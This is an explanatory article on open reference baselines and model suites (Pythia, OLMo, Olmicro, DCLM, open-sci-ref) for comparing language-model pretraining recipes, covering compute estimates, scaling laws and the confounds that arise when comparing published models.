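# Open reference baselines for comparing ways of pretraining language models

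## What a reference baseline is and why published models cannot serve as one

An open reference baseline is a language model training run that other researchers can compare their own runs against. Its makers document it closely enough for others to repeat, and release it with its logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A suite is a set of such runs that share one recipe and vary in chosen respects, such as size or dataset. Suites are needed because researchers who claim that a new dataset, optimizer or model design produces better models usually support the claim with a table in which their model scores higher than models published by other groups. Those models differ from the new one in many ways, so the table rarely shows whether the proposed change caused the higher score.

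### Pretraining, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a program called a tokenizer cuts text into them using a fixed vocabulary. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, about a hundred million in small research models and hundreds of billions or more in large ones. Pretraining is the stage in which the parameters first take useful values. The training program feeds the model a huge amount of text in batches and compares its probabilities with the tokens that came next. An optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, then shifts each of them slightly to make those tokens more probable. The size of the shifts depends on the learning rate, which normally rises at the start of a run and falls towards the end on a schedule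 the researchers choose.

A model's token budget is the number of tokens it is trained on. Its recipe is everything else that determines the training run, except the model's size: the dataset, tokenizer, architecture (how the model's computation is structured), optimizer, hyperparameters such as the peak learning rate, and schedule.

The most direct measure of the result is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Validation loss is the loss on text that the researchers kept out of training. It is quick to compute and changes smoothly, but it gives little idea of what a model can do, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers. ARC-Challenge contains school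 science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, and MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects. Nearly all of these questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions like a chatbot, so evaluators infer its answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. They can list lettered options and check which letter is most probable, or leave the options out and check which answer's own wording is most probable (the cloze format). In the cloze format, evaluators usually correct for length because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. The score depends on the format, the length correction, and any solved examples (shots) placed before each question.

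### Training compute and compute-optimal models

Researchers state the cost of a run as its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it uses, and they usually estimate it as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. An appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, derives the 6. Passing one token forward through a layer takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the layer to find out how to change it: two operations per parameter go into the gradient for the layer's inputs, and two more into the gradient for its weights. A model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens therefore costs

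6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (350 × 10⁹) = 3.57 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

The estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out part of the computation used by attention, the operation by which the model relates tokens to one another. A fuller count for the Llama 2 models in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12% above 6ND for the 7B model and 20% above for the 70B. Most of this error cancels when the models being compared are similar in size and shape.

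A fixed amount of compute can pay for a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the final loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that no model can get below, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the tokens increase. Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means that at the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. A model at that split is called compute-optimal. The fits implied that size and tokens should grow in nearly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a 1B model and 205 billion for a 10B one. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues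 used the same compute as Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%.

The ratio has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts behind the original fit can be interpreted in three ways that differ by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under each interpretation, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. But it depends on the training recipe. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which higher-quality data made a lower ratio optimal.

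Few widely used small models are trained near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers who expect heavy use will overtrain a small model, using more tokens than that ratio calls for, because the model will be cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one or two tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900. The ratio varies widely even among models of similar size. The token budgets listed in *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) work out to about 770 tokens per parameter for Gemma 2 2B and 12,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Someone who compares a new 1.5B model with these two because their parameter counts are similar is comparing it with training runs that differ about fivefold in compute.

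### Weights, leaderboards and suites

Most models that people call open are open-weight models, meaning that the developer publishes the final parameters and anyone can run, test or adapt them. Comparing recipes requires training the model again with one thing changed, and the parameters alone do not make that possible. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a public pretraining dataset, noted that the data behind Llama 3 and Mixtral was not public and that very little was known about how it was assembled. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts the models it compares against into "fully-open" and "open-weights".

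Disclosure has since worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. Those are the first two facts needed to place a model on a comparison chart. Open-weight developers scored higher than closed ones on every part of the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though some prominent open-weight developers, including Alibaba, were still quite opaque.

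Leaderboards such as the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM solve a different part of the problem. They put many finished models through the same test set-up, so the scores measure the same thing, but they don't control how the models were trained. This makes them useful for choosing a model and nearly useless for choosing a dataset. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) also found, in *OLMES*, that most model makers do not use the leaderboards' settings in their own papers.

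A suite also holds the training constant. For example, *SwaFlow* (2026) is a suite of flow language models, which work differently from the next-token models described above. Its release contains 386 full training states that others can evaluate or resume, the order in which the models saw the data, the configuration of every run, and evaluation code that also works on checkpoints from elsewhere. A researcher can go back to a chosen point in training, change one setting, and compare the new continuation with the original.

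Even complete releases can change over time. The audit *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reports that the dataset published for reproducing Olmo 3 7B changed after the model was trained, when removal notices replaced some redacted documents. Anyone who reruns the recipe today will train on slightly different text.

### Why a gap between published models has no single cause

*Arkios* (2026) follows the usual practice of comparing a new model with published ones, though more carefully than most papers. It describes a small English–Nepali model from August 2026 that has its own tokenizer and scores 0.416 on ARC-Challenge. "For orientation", the paper also gives published scores for three open models of comparable size: 0.26 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.30 for TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.31 for OLMo-1B. Arkios beats all three with about a tenth of the training tokens or less. Something in its recipe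 may be unusually efficient, but these scores don't show what.

The difference in training data could account for the whole gap. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71B-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, changing only the dataset. Moving from FineWeb, a broad filtered web crawl, to FineWeb-Edu, the part of it that a classifier rated as educational, raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%. The rise on ARC is about as large as the gap between Arkios and OLMo-1B.

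The tokenizer can also affect results. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing only how the tokenizer splits digits shifted accuracy on mathematics tasks by about 20%. Existing models cannot be used to isolate such effects, so *TokSuite* (2025) trained 14 new ones that share initialization, architecture and data and differ only in the tokenizer.

Published per-token losses are also comparable only when the tokenizer and the validation text are both the same. Loss is an average per token, and two tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.8 with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 3.3 with tokens that average five. Dividing each loss by ln 2 and by the bytes per token gives 1.01 bits per byte for the first model and 0.95 for the second, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher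 loss. Meister uses bits per byte for this reason.

Learning-rate schedules cause a subtler problem, because a checkpoint taken partway through a run is no substitute for a finished run on the same number of tokens. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues advised putting a tenfold increase in compute mostly into model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement with their own result to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule length for every model and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than they would have been in runs planned to stop there, so short training looked less effective than it was. The same effect appears in the first release of the open-sci-ref suite. *open-sci-ref 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues,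 2025) reports that scores climbed once the learning rate began its final descent, 240 billion tokens into a run of 300 billion.

Differences in architecture and tuning also affect published scores. Some groups search hard for good hyperparameters while others take the first setting that works, so a published score mixes the quality of the idea with the effort of the search. Even the well-known comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher was confounded, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly modified tokenizer and a somewhat different data mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that AdamW improved both the loss and the later task scores, so the better split between model size and training tokens cannot be credited with all of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU.

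The last factor is the evaluation itself, which can change a score more than most changes of recipe do. Gu and colleagues collected the ARC-Challenge scores that different sources had published for the same models. Scores for Llama 2 13B ranged from 48.8 to 67.6. It was nearly level with Llama 3 8B on the Hugging Face leaderboard (59.4 against 60.2) but trailed it by 11 points on the Llama 3 model card. Question format is a large part of this. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with lettered options and in the cloze format, without solved examples. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 77.8% with lettered options and 41.5% in the cloze format. On HellaSwag, the cloze format gave the higher accuracy, 70.8% against 34.4%.

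Such differences can reduce a model's score to chance. Penedo and colleagues reported 37% on MMLU for their FineWeb-Edu model. When Nezhurina and colleagues used their own set-up to evaluate the Hugging Face model trained on the same dataset, it scored 25%, the same as guessing. The test format probably explains most of the gap, since their test presented lettered options, which small models handle badly without instruction-like training data.

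Arkios shows the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. Its ARC-Challenge score ranges from 0.341 to 0.417 depending on the number of shots and the length correction. Its makers withdrew an earlier score of 0.434, which came from 500 of the 1,172 questions with an unrecorded length correction. Even 0.341 is higher than the scores of all three older models, so Arkios may well be the better model for its token budget. But we cannot tell from published scores whether any advantage comes from its data, its tokenizer or some other part of the recipe.

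### Two datasets under two recipes

A small experiment illustrates the problem. It compares models trained on C4, a standard filtered web crawl from 2019, with models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a newer and, by most accounts, better dataset. For the FineWeb study, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, trained a 1.7B model on each dataset for 350 billion tokens, using the Llama architecture, the GPT-2 tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same datasets for only 300 billion tokens, using the open-sci-ref recipe, which has a different tokenizer, longer sequences and a modified architecture. They then evaluated all four models in the same set-up and averaged accuracy over 11 benchmarks.

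| Recipe | Dataset | Token budget | Training compute (FLOPs) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | 11-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | C4 | 350B | 3.57 × 10²¹ | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.506 |
| Hugging Face | FineWeb-Edu | 350B | 3.57 × 10²¹ | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.541 |
| open-sci-ref | C4 | 300B | 3.06 × 10²¹ | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.548 |
| open-sci-ref | FineWeb-Edu | 300B | 3.06 × 10²¹ | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.567 |

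FineWeb-Edu beats C4 by 0.035 with the Hugging Face recipe and by 0.019 with the open-sci-ref recipe. But a researcher who trained on C4 with the open-sci-ref recipe and compared the result with the published Hugging Face model for FineWeb-Edu would see C4 ahead, 0.548 to 0.541, with 14% less compute. They would wrongly report that the older dataset is better and more efficient.

Changing the recipe while keeping C4 makes a difference of 0.042, and changing the dataset within the Hugging Face recipe makes a difference of 0.035. The mixed comparison combines the two differences with opposite signs, so it mistakenly favours C4 by 0.007. Detecting this mistake requires the other two runs as well as the two published numbers.

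Scores on the separate benchmarks are less misleading than their average, in which gains from the recipe on some tasks can hide losses from the data on others. On ARC-Challenge, FineWeb-Edu leads by 0.14 under either recipe and by 0.12 in the mixed comparison. On HellaSwag, C4 leads slightly under both recipes, and the better recipe widens its lead to 0.06.

The exact figures are uncertain. In the August 2025 release, the open-sci-ref run on FineWeb-Edu averaged 0.549, only 0.001 above the C4 run. The later release raised that average by 0.018 to 0.567, a change about as large as the whole dataset effect it now shows. FineWeb-Edu's lead over C4 is firmer under the Hugging Face recipe than under the open-sci-ref recipe. C4's lead of 0.007 in the mixed comparison may be noise. The lesson holds even if C4 is not truly ahead, because FineWeb-Edu's advantage of 0.035, which is clear when the recipe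 is constant, disappears when the recipe changes.

### The two demands on a reference

Nezhurina and colleagues set two requirements for a reference run. The first is that it must be fully specified, including the composition of the dataset, the tokenizer, architecture, optimizer and schedule, the compute budget and the evaluation protocol. A newcomer can then copy everything except one part, which becomes the only candidate cause of a difference in score. With the full Hugging Face recipe, the imaginary researcher in the C4 experiment could have trained on C4 in the same way and found that FineWeb-Edu scored higher.

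Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that full specification has a limit. A shared tokenizer may suit some kinds of text better than others, and they tuned their shared hyperparameters on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which may favour those two datasets. A controlled comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing one dataset with another under that particular recipe, and a different recipe could change the size of the gap and sometimes its direction. Tuning separately for each dataset would not solve this, because the tuning effort would then vary along with the data.

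A reference baseline must also cover a wide enough range of model sizes and token budgets to show a trend, since people who test a recipe on small models nearly always hope to use it on larger ones. The open-sci-ref suite runs from 0.13B to 1.7B parameters, and one of its datasets, MixtureVitae, ranks eighth of nine at the smallest size and fourth at the largest. Anyone comparing datasets only at 0.13B would have discarded it. Two sizes are better than one but can still mislead. If the smaller model trained badly, for instance because of a poor learning rate, its score is too low, and the recipe appears to improve unusually fast with scale.

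## Choosing among the public suites

A suite's runs can show the effects only of what its makers varied. If they trained every model on one dataset, the runs can show how model size affects results on that dataset, but not whether another dataset would do better. So a researcher has to decide first which part of the recipe to study. The best choice is a suite that already varies that part, and the next best is one that takes little enough compute to rerun with that part replaced.

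Pythia, from EleutherAI, and Olmicro, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), suit questions about how abilities develop during training because they come in several sizes with many checkpoints. PolyPythias repeats the smaller Pythia models with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, and so shows roughly how much results vary by chance. DCLM, DataDecide and open-sci-ref are for comparing datasets. Ai2's OLMo models are large, thoroughly documented runs that can serve as controls for changes to the architecture or training software. Delphi and the ArchSpace ladders have narrower purposes. Delphi is for forecasting large runs from small ones, and the ArchSpace ladders are for comparing architectures.

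| Suite | Model sizes | Token budget per run | Tokens per parameter | Datasets and seeds | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B | 300B | 25–4,300 | The Pile, standard and deduplicated; 1 seed | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | 300B | 730–21,400 | Standard Pile; 10 seeds | 154 per run |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | 4T, 5T | 570, 380 | One mixture | Throughout training |
| OLMo ladder | 190M–1.3B | 3.8B–256B | 20–200 | The OLMo 2 mixture | Every 200–1,000 steps |
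| Olmicro | 275M–2.7B | 623B–5.27T | About 2,000 | One mixture | 1,707 in all |
| DCLM | 412M–6.9B | 8.2B–276B | 20 or 40 | The user's choice from a fixed pool | None from the filtering experiments |
| DataDecide | 150M–1B | Up to 100B | About 100 at 1B | 25 datasets; 3 seeds | Over 30,000 in all |
| open-sci-ref | 0.13B–1.7B | 50B–1T | About 180 for 1.7B at 300B | 9 datasets | Throughout training |

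Tokens per parameter vary about a thousandfold across the table. A model of roughly 1B parameters is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter in DCLM, 100 in DataDecide and 2,000 in Olmicro. Someone who plans to overtrain a small model heavily will probably learn more from runs near the upper end of that range.

### Pythia

In 2023, no public family of models let researchers study training and scale together. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the candidates and counted the checkpoints available for the least-documented model in each family: 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM and two for Meta's OPT. They then trained models of eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, and saved 154 checkpoints for each. Smaller models added later have brought the suite to ten sizes, starting at 14M.

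All the models in a set were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, in batches of about 2.1 million tokens, over 143,000 training steps. The checkpoints cover the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step after that. EleutherAI also published the prepared data and a script that rebuilds the exact sequence of batches. A user can therefore pick any checkpoint, list the text the model had been trained on by then, and resume training from that point with something changed.

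Biderman and colleagues used the known data order to test how pronouns in the training text affect gender bias. For models of four sizes, they repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, about 7% of the run, with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to the stereotyped gender, models of every size gave fewer stereotyped answers, and the 6.9B model came to favour the opposite of the stereotype. The known order also let the researchers test whether models memorise late text more readily than early text, and they found that a passage's position in training made little difference.

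Pythia varies its training data in only one way, by removing near-duplicate documents. Biderman and colleagues trained one set of eight models on the standard Pile, a curated collection of English text that comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, and another set on a deduplicated copy with 207 billion tokens. Earlier work had led them to expect better models from the deduplicated text, but they found no clear benefit. They suggested that the Pile's deliberate repetition of some sources may not affect training the way ordinary duplication does, or that earlier gains from deduplication reflected the quality of the data used in those studies.

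That is weak evidence against deduplication. Each run used 300 billion tokens, so the models trained on the standard Pile did not finish one pass through it, while those trained on the deduplicated copy made about one and a half passes. The comparison therefore changes both the amount of repetition between documents and the number of passes. Biderman and colleagues looked for harm from the second pass and found none, but with one seed per model they could easily have missed a small gain or loss. Comparing two versions of a 2020 corpus is also little help in choosing between today's datasets.

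Comparisons between sizes also need some care. Every model is trained on the same number of tokens, so the 12B model gets about 25 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, and the 70M model gets about 4,300. This design works well for measuring how size affects models trained on identical text, but less well for measuring the benefit of a larger compute budget, since nobody with a larger budget would keep the token count fixed. Depth also changes unevenly with size. The 410M model has 24 layers, the 1B model 16 and the 1.4B model 24, so a trend across sizes partly reflects differences in depth.

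Pythia's recipe now looks old. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which announces a suite meant to update Pythia, reports that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens of context. *Olmicro* (2026), the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR's summary of the accompanying technical report, adds that the 12B model solves under 5% of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. It also notes that Pythia uses a standard transformer design and a single stage of pretraining. Newer recipes usually follow the main stage with a shorter one on selected, higher-quality text.

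Biderman and colleagues deliberately put consistency ahead of performance in Pythia, using one batch size and one layer design at every scale, even where common wisdom held that these would hurt small models. The Pythia models still matched OPT models of the same size. But a new method that improves on the Pythia recipe may only fix a weakness that current recipes no longer have. Pythia remains useful for studying memorisation or the order in which models learn things, where an old recipe matters less.

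### OLMo as a full-size control

Ai2's OLMo models come in fewer sizes than Pythia and perform much better. The current full-size generation is Olmo 3, released in November 2025 at 7B and 32B parameters and updated to Olmo 3.1 that December. Ai2 publishes the data, code, training logs and checkpoints from every stage. Wolfe judged in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that these were enough to retrain the models from scratch.

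Google has since reproduced the 7B model. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, repeated the pretraining and the mid-training stage that follows it, using Google's training software and chips (TPUs) instead of Ai2's software and GPUs. Their model matched the original on both the loss curve and held-out measures. Ai2's team co-wrote the post, so the replication was not fully independent. It is still the most demanding test of documentation that any of these suites has passed, because getting the same model on different software and hardware leaves little room for undocumented details in the recipe.

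Olmo 3 7B has also served as a control. In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. Attention looks back at every earlier token, while a recurrent layer carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Ai2 (2026) reported clear gains over Olmo 3 7B in a controlled comparison.

Because both models came with intermediate checkpoints, later work could compare them throughout training. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) matched 30 pairs of checkpoints by training step and measured the difference in loss on text from six domains. In every domain and at all 30 steps, the difference favoured the hybrid more on a subset of tokens chosen to sharpen the contrast than on all tokens. This is weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments would give, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other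 and the final pair guided the choice of tokens. But comparing only the finished models could not have shown whether the pattern was present from early in training.

OLMo's weakness as a reference is that Ai2 designed it to produce good models, and each version has one data mixture. Ai2 has changed the data along with other parts of the recipe between generations, so a difference between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 cannot be credited to the data. Testing a dataset against OLMo requires rerunning the recipe with that dataset, which very few groups can do at 7B parameters and several trillion tokens.

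### The rules of the OLMo model ladder

A model ladder reduces the compute needed for the rerun. It is a series of models of increasing size whose settings follow fixed rules, so that the small models behave as much as possible like scaled-down versions of the large one. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues built one for OLMo 2 in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained models of four sizes, each at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for 16 runs in total. All 16 used the same architecture and data mixture as OLMo 2 7B and 13B, the two models whose results the ladder was meant to predict.

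They started from the settings of the 7B model and extrapolated downwards:

| Model | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Batch size (tokens) | Peak learning rate | Warm-up steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 3.8B | 0.52M | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 363 |
| 370M | 7.4B | 0.79M | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 472 |
| 760M | 15.2B | 1.31M | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 578 |
| 1.3B | 25.6B | 1.57M | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 813 |
| 7B (target) | | 4.19M | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 |

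The peak learning rate falls roughly with the cube root of model size. The largest ladder model has 6.7 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its peak learning rate is lower by a factor of 1.87, close to the cube root of 6.7 (1.89). The batch size triples over the same range. The warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak, takes 5% of the steps in the shortest run at each size.

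After the warm-up, the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the length of that curve to each run, so all 16 models finish their schedules. This avoids the problem Kaplan's group had when they read losses from unfinished runs. The 7B target had a similar problem, because Ai2 had set its schedule for 5 trillion tokens and stopped at 3.9 trillion. Bhagia and colleagues trained it for another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, so that it could be compared fairly with the ladder.

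The grid of sizes and token budgets contains finished runs that differ only in tokens and others that differ mainly in size, so a formula fitted to them can separate the two effects, which is not possible with Pythia. The whole grid used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. A single 1.7B run in the FineWeb experiments used about two-thirds as much compute as the whole grid.

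Bhagia and colleagues predicted benchmark scores by fitting Hoffmann's formula to the loss on the correct answers, then fitting an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The predictions for both targets came within 2 percentage points on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks. Over all eight benchmarks the average error was about 4 points, and the method underestimated accuracy on ARC-Challenge. An error of that size is fine for planning a run but larger than many of the differences between recipes that researchers want to detect.

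Like the large models, the ladder uses only one data mixture, but its rules can be reused to compare datasets. A researcher can train the 16 models, or only the smaller ones, on OLMo's data and again on a new dataset, and get two curves that differ only in the data. This comparison assumes that settings derived from OLMo's 7B model suit the new dataset equally well.

### Olmicro

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026, after researchers asked for small, open models they could study on modest hardware. Its five models range from 275M to 2.7B parameters and share a hybrid architecture with four recurrent layers for every attention layer. According to the developer forum's summary, existing models did not meet this need. Small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 learned partly from larger teacher models (distillation), so differences between sizes reflect both size and the teacher's influence.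 Fully open families with strong results, such as Olmo 3, start at 7B and are expensive to experiment with.

Pythia trains every model size on the same tokens, while Olmicro pretrains every size on 2,000 tokens per parameter, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. Pretraining takes 423 billion tokens for the smallest model and 5.07 trillion for the largest. Each model then trains on 100 billion tokens of selected text and another 100 billion to extend its context to 64,000 tokens. The supply of pretraining text, about 6 trillion tokens, limits this design to models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

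With the ratio fixed, training compute roughly triples from each model size to the next. Ai2 fitted a trend to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller models and predicted the 2.7B model's score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging for testing recipes on small models, but it rests on a single held-out model only about twice the size of the largest one in the fit. It also applies only at that ratio. Olmicro has no finished pretraining runs at other ratios, so it cannot show how a 1.4B model would perform with half or twice the tokens.

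Olmicro's checkpoints are easier to branch from than Olmo 3's. PyTorchKR explains that Olmo 3 went through its training stages in one continuous run, keeping the optimizer's state from one stage to the next. In Olmicro, the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage loads only the weights and starts a new optimizer. Researchers can therefore run their own second stage from any pretraining checkpoint, the same way Ai2 did. The release contains 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps for most of training. Ai2 has also added shorter experiments that compare architectures under matched conditions.

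The recipe is also competitive. By Ai2's measurements, the 2.7B model averages 56.5 across five groups of benchmarks, against 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. The 2.7B model is weaker than Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B in mathematics and code. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. Olmicro is now the better starting point for studying training dynamics, unless the researcher needs a plain transformer, runs repeated with different random seeds, or comparison with the many published results on Pythia.

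### DCLM's pool and competition scales

DCLM (DataComp for language models) fixes the training recipe, and the user chooses the data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a candidate pool of about 240 trillion tokens, extracted from the Common Crawl web archive up to the end of 2022. A participant writes a filter that selects text from this pool, trains a model on the selection with the fixed recipe, and runs a standard set of evaluations. In a separate track, participants may add text from other sources.

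The fixed pool removes a confounder that affects most comparisons of published datasets. FineWeb and C4, for example, differ both in how their makers filtered the web and in which years of the web they filtered. When two filters start from the same pages, any difference between the resulting datasets comes from the filters.

Because few groups can afford a 7B run for each idea, DCLM offers five competition scales:

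| Scale | Parameters | Token budget | Training compute (FLOPs) | Pool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412M | 8.2B | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 469B |
| 1B-1x | 1.4B | 28.8B | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.64T |
| 3B-1x | 2.8B | 55.9B | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.18T |
| 7B-1x | 6.9B | 138B | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 7.85T |
| 7B-2x | 6.9B | 276B | 1.1 × 10²² | 15.7T |

"1x" means about 20 tokens per parameter and "2x" means 40. The pool shrinks with the model, so at every scale it holds about 57 times as many tokens as the run needs. If the pool didn't shrink, a very strict filter could look good at the smallest scale, where it needs only 8 billion tokens, and then run out of text at the largest. Because it does, a filter that keeps 1% of the pool yields about 57% of the tokens the run needs at every scale, and the model has to read the selection almost twice.

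Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments to arrive at their recommended dataset. They published that dataset and models trained on it, but not the models from the experiments, which is the main drawback for later users. Scoring the rejected filters on a newer benchmark, or with a different question format, requires training those models again, and one 7B-1x run takes slightly more compute than the entire OLMo ladder. DataDecide partly avoids this problem by releasing the models trained on each of its 25 datasets, though only up to 1B parameters.

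### Who keeps the suites up to date

A suite's maintainers have to choose between keeping it current and keeping it stable. EleutherAI has kept Pythia's recipe mostly unchanged since 2023, which preserves comparisons with earlier work. Pythia's main extension, PolyPythias (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), added nine seeds at five sizes with the original hyperparameters and code. The open-sci-ref group revised its suite instead, so anyone who cites one of its scores needs to give the version.

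Ai2 maintains OLMo, Olmicro and DataDecide, so a good part of this field depends on one institute. It updates its resources by replacing them. Its *OLMo* code repository, which accompanied the early models, is now marked as out of date and inactive, and its page directs users to the newer OLMo-core. Parts of a release can also arrive late. When Ai2 published Olmo Hybrid's code and checkpoints, the model card listed the training logs as "coming soon".

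In June 2026, researchers publicly asked whether Ai2 would keep training OLMo models from scratch. In a statement on 30 November, Ai2 wrote that its "commitment to making high impact AI research broadly accessible remains unchanged" and announced four releases for that week, covering small language models, agents for research and web navigation, and a multimodal model. Ai2 trained the small language models, called Olmicro, from scratch, but its statement included no plans for a larger successor to Olmo 3.

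Pythia and Olmicro both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them. A group that plans to rely on either for several years can keep its own copy of the weights, data and code, and record which version it used.

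## Building a suite: architecture, data, tuning and release

If a group can't answer its question with an existing suite, it has to build its own or add runs to someone else's. Either way, it must choose an architecture, datasets, token budgets and training settings, and each choice limits what users can conclude from the runs. open-sci-ref-0.02 is a good example of this process because Nezhurina and colleagues published settings from their tuning runs as well as the ones they kept. Some of their choices are also open to dispute.

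### One architecture at four sizes

The models are transformers based on Meta's Llama design. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, expanding its list to a larger width and shrinking it again.

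| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Feed-forward width | Feed-forward width ÷ width | Tokens per parameter at 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 22 | 512 | 8 | 2,256 | 4.4 | 2,300 |
| 0.4B | 22 | 1,024 | 16 | 3,840 | 3.8 | 750 |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 32 | 5,440 | 2.7 | 230 |
| 1.7B | 24 | 2,048 | 32 | 8,192 | 4.0 | 180 |

Each of the first two steps in model size roughly triples the parameters, but the 1.7B model is only 1.3 times the size of the 1.3B one. Those two have the same depth, width and number of heads and differ only in their feed-forward blocks. Comparing them measures the benefit of wider feed-forward blocks, which may differ from the benefit of enlarging the whole model. The 1.7B size is still useful because it matches the Hugging Face models that Nezhurina's group used to check its recipe.

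The design departs from standard Llama in two ways. The first is QK-Norm. Attention compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens by taking dot products. If these vectors grow during training, the dot products can become large enough to make training unstable. QK-Norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the comparison.

The second departure from Llama is that every linear layer has a bias, a set of constants added to the layer's output. Nezhurina's group kept biases because removing them from the 1.3B model made results worse in runs of 50 billion tokens. A test at one model size and one short training length is weak evidence for all four models. But biases add very few parameters and almost no compute, and a reference needs a sound architecture more than an optimal one.

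They also tested two settings that made little difference. Training with sequences of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens gave the same average score, as long as the number of tokens in each batch stayed constant. The benchmarks consist of short questions and passages, so they could hardly have shown a benefit from longer sequences. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had no relevant effect either.

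### Nine datasets and three token budgets

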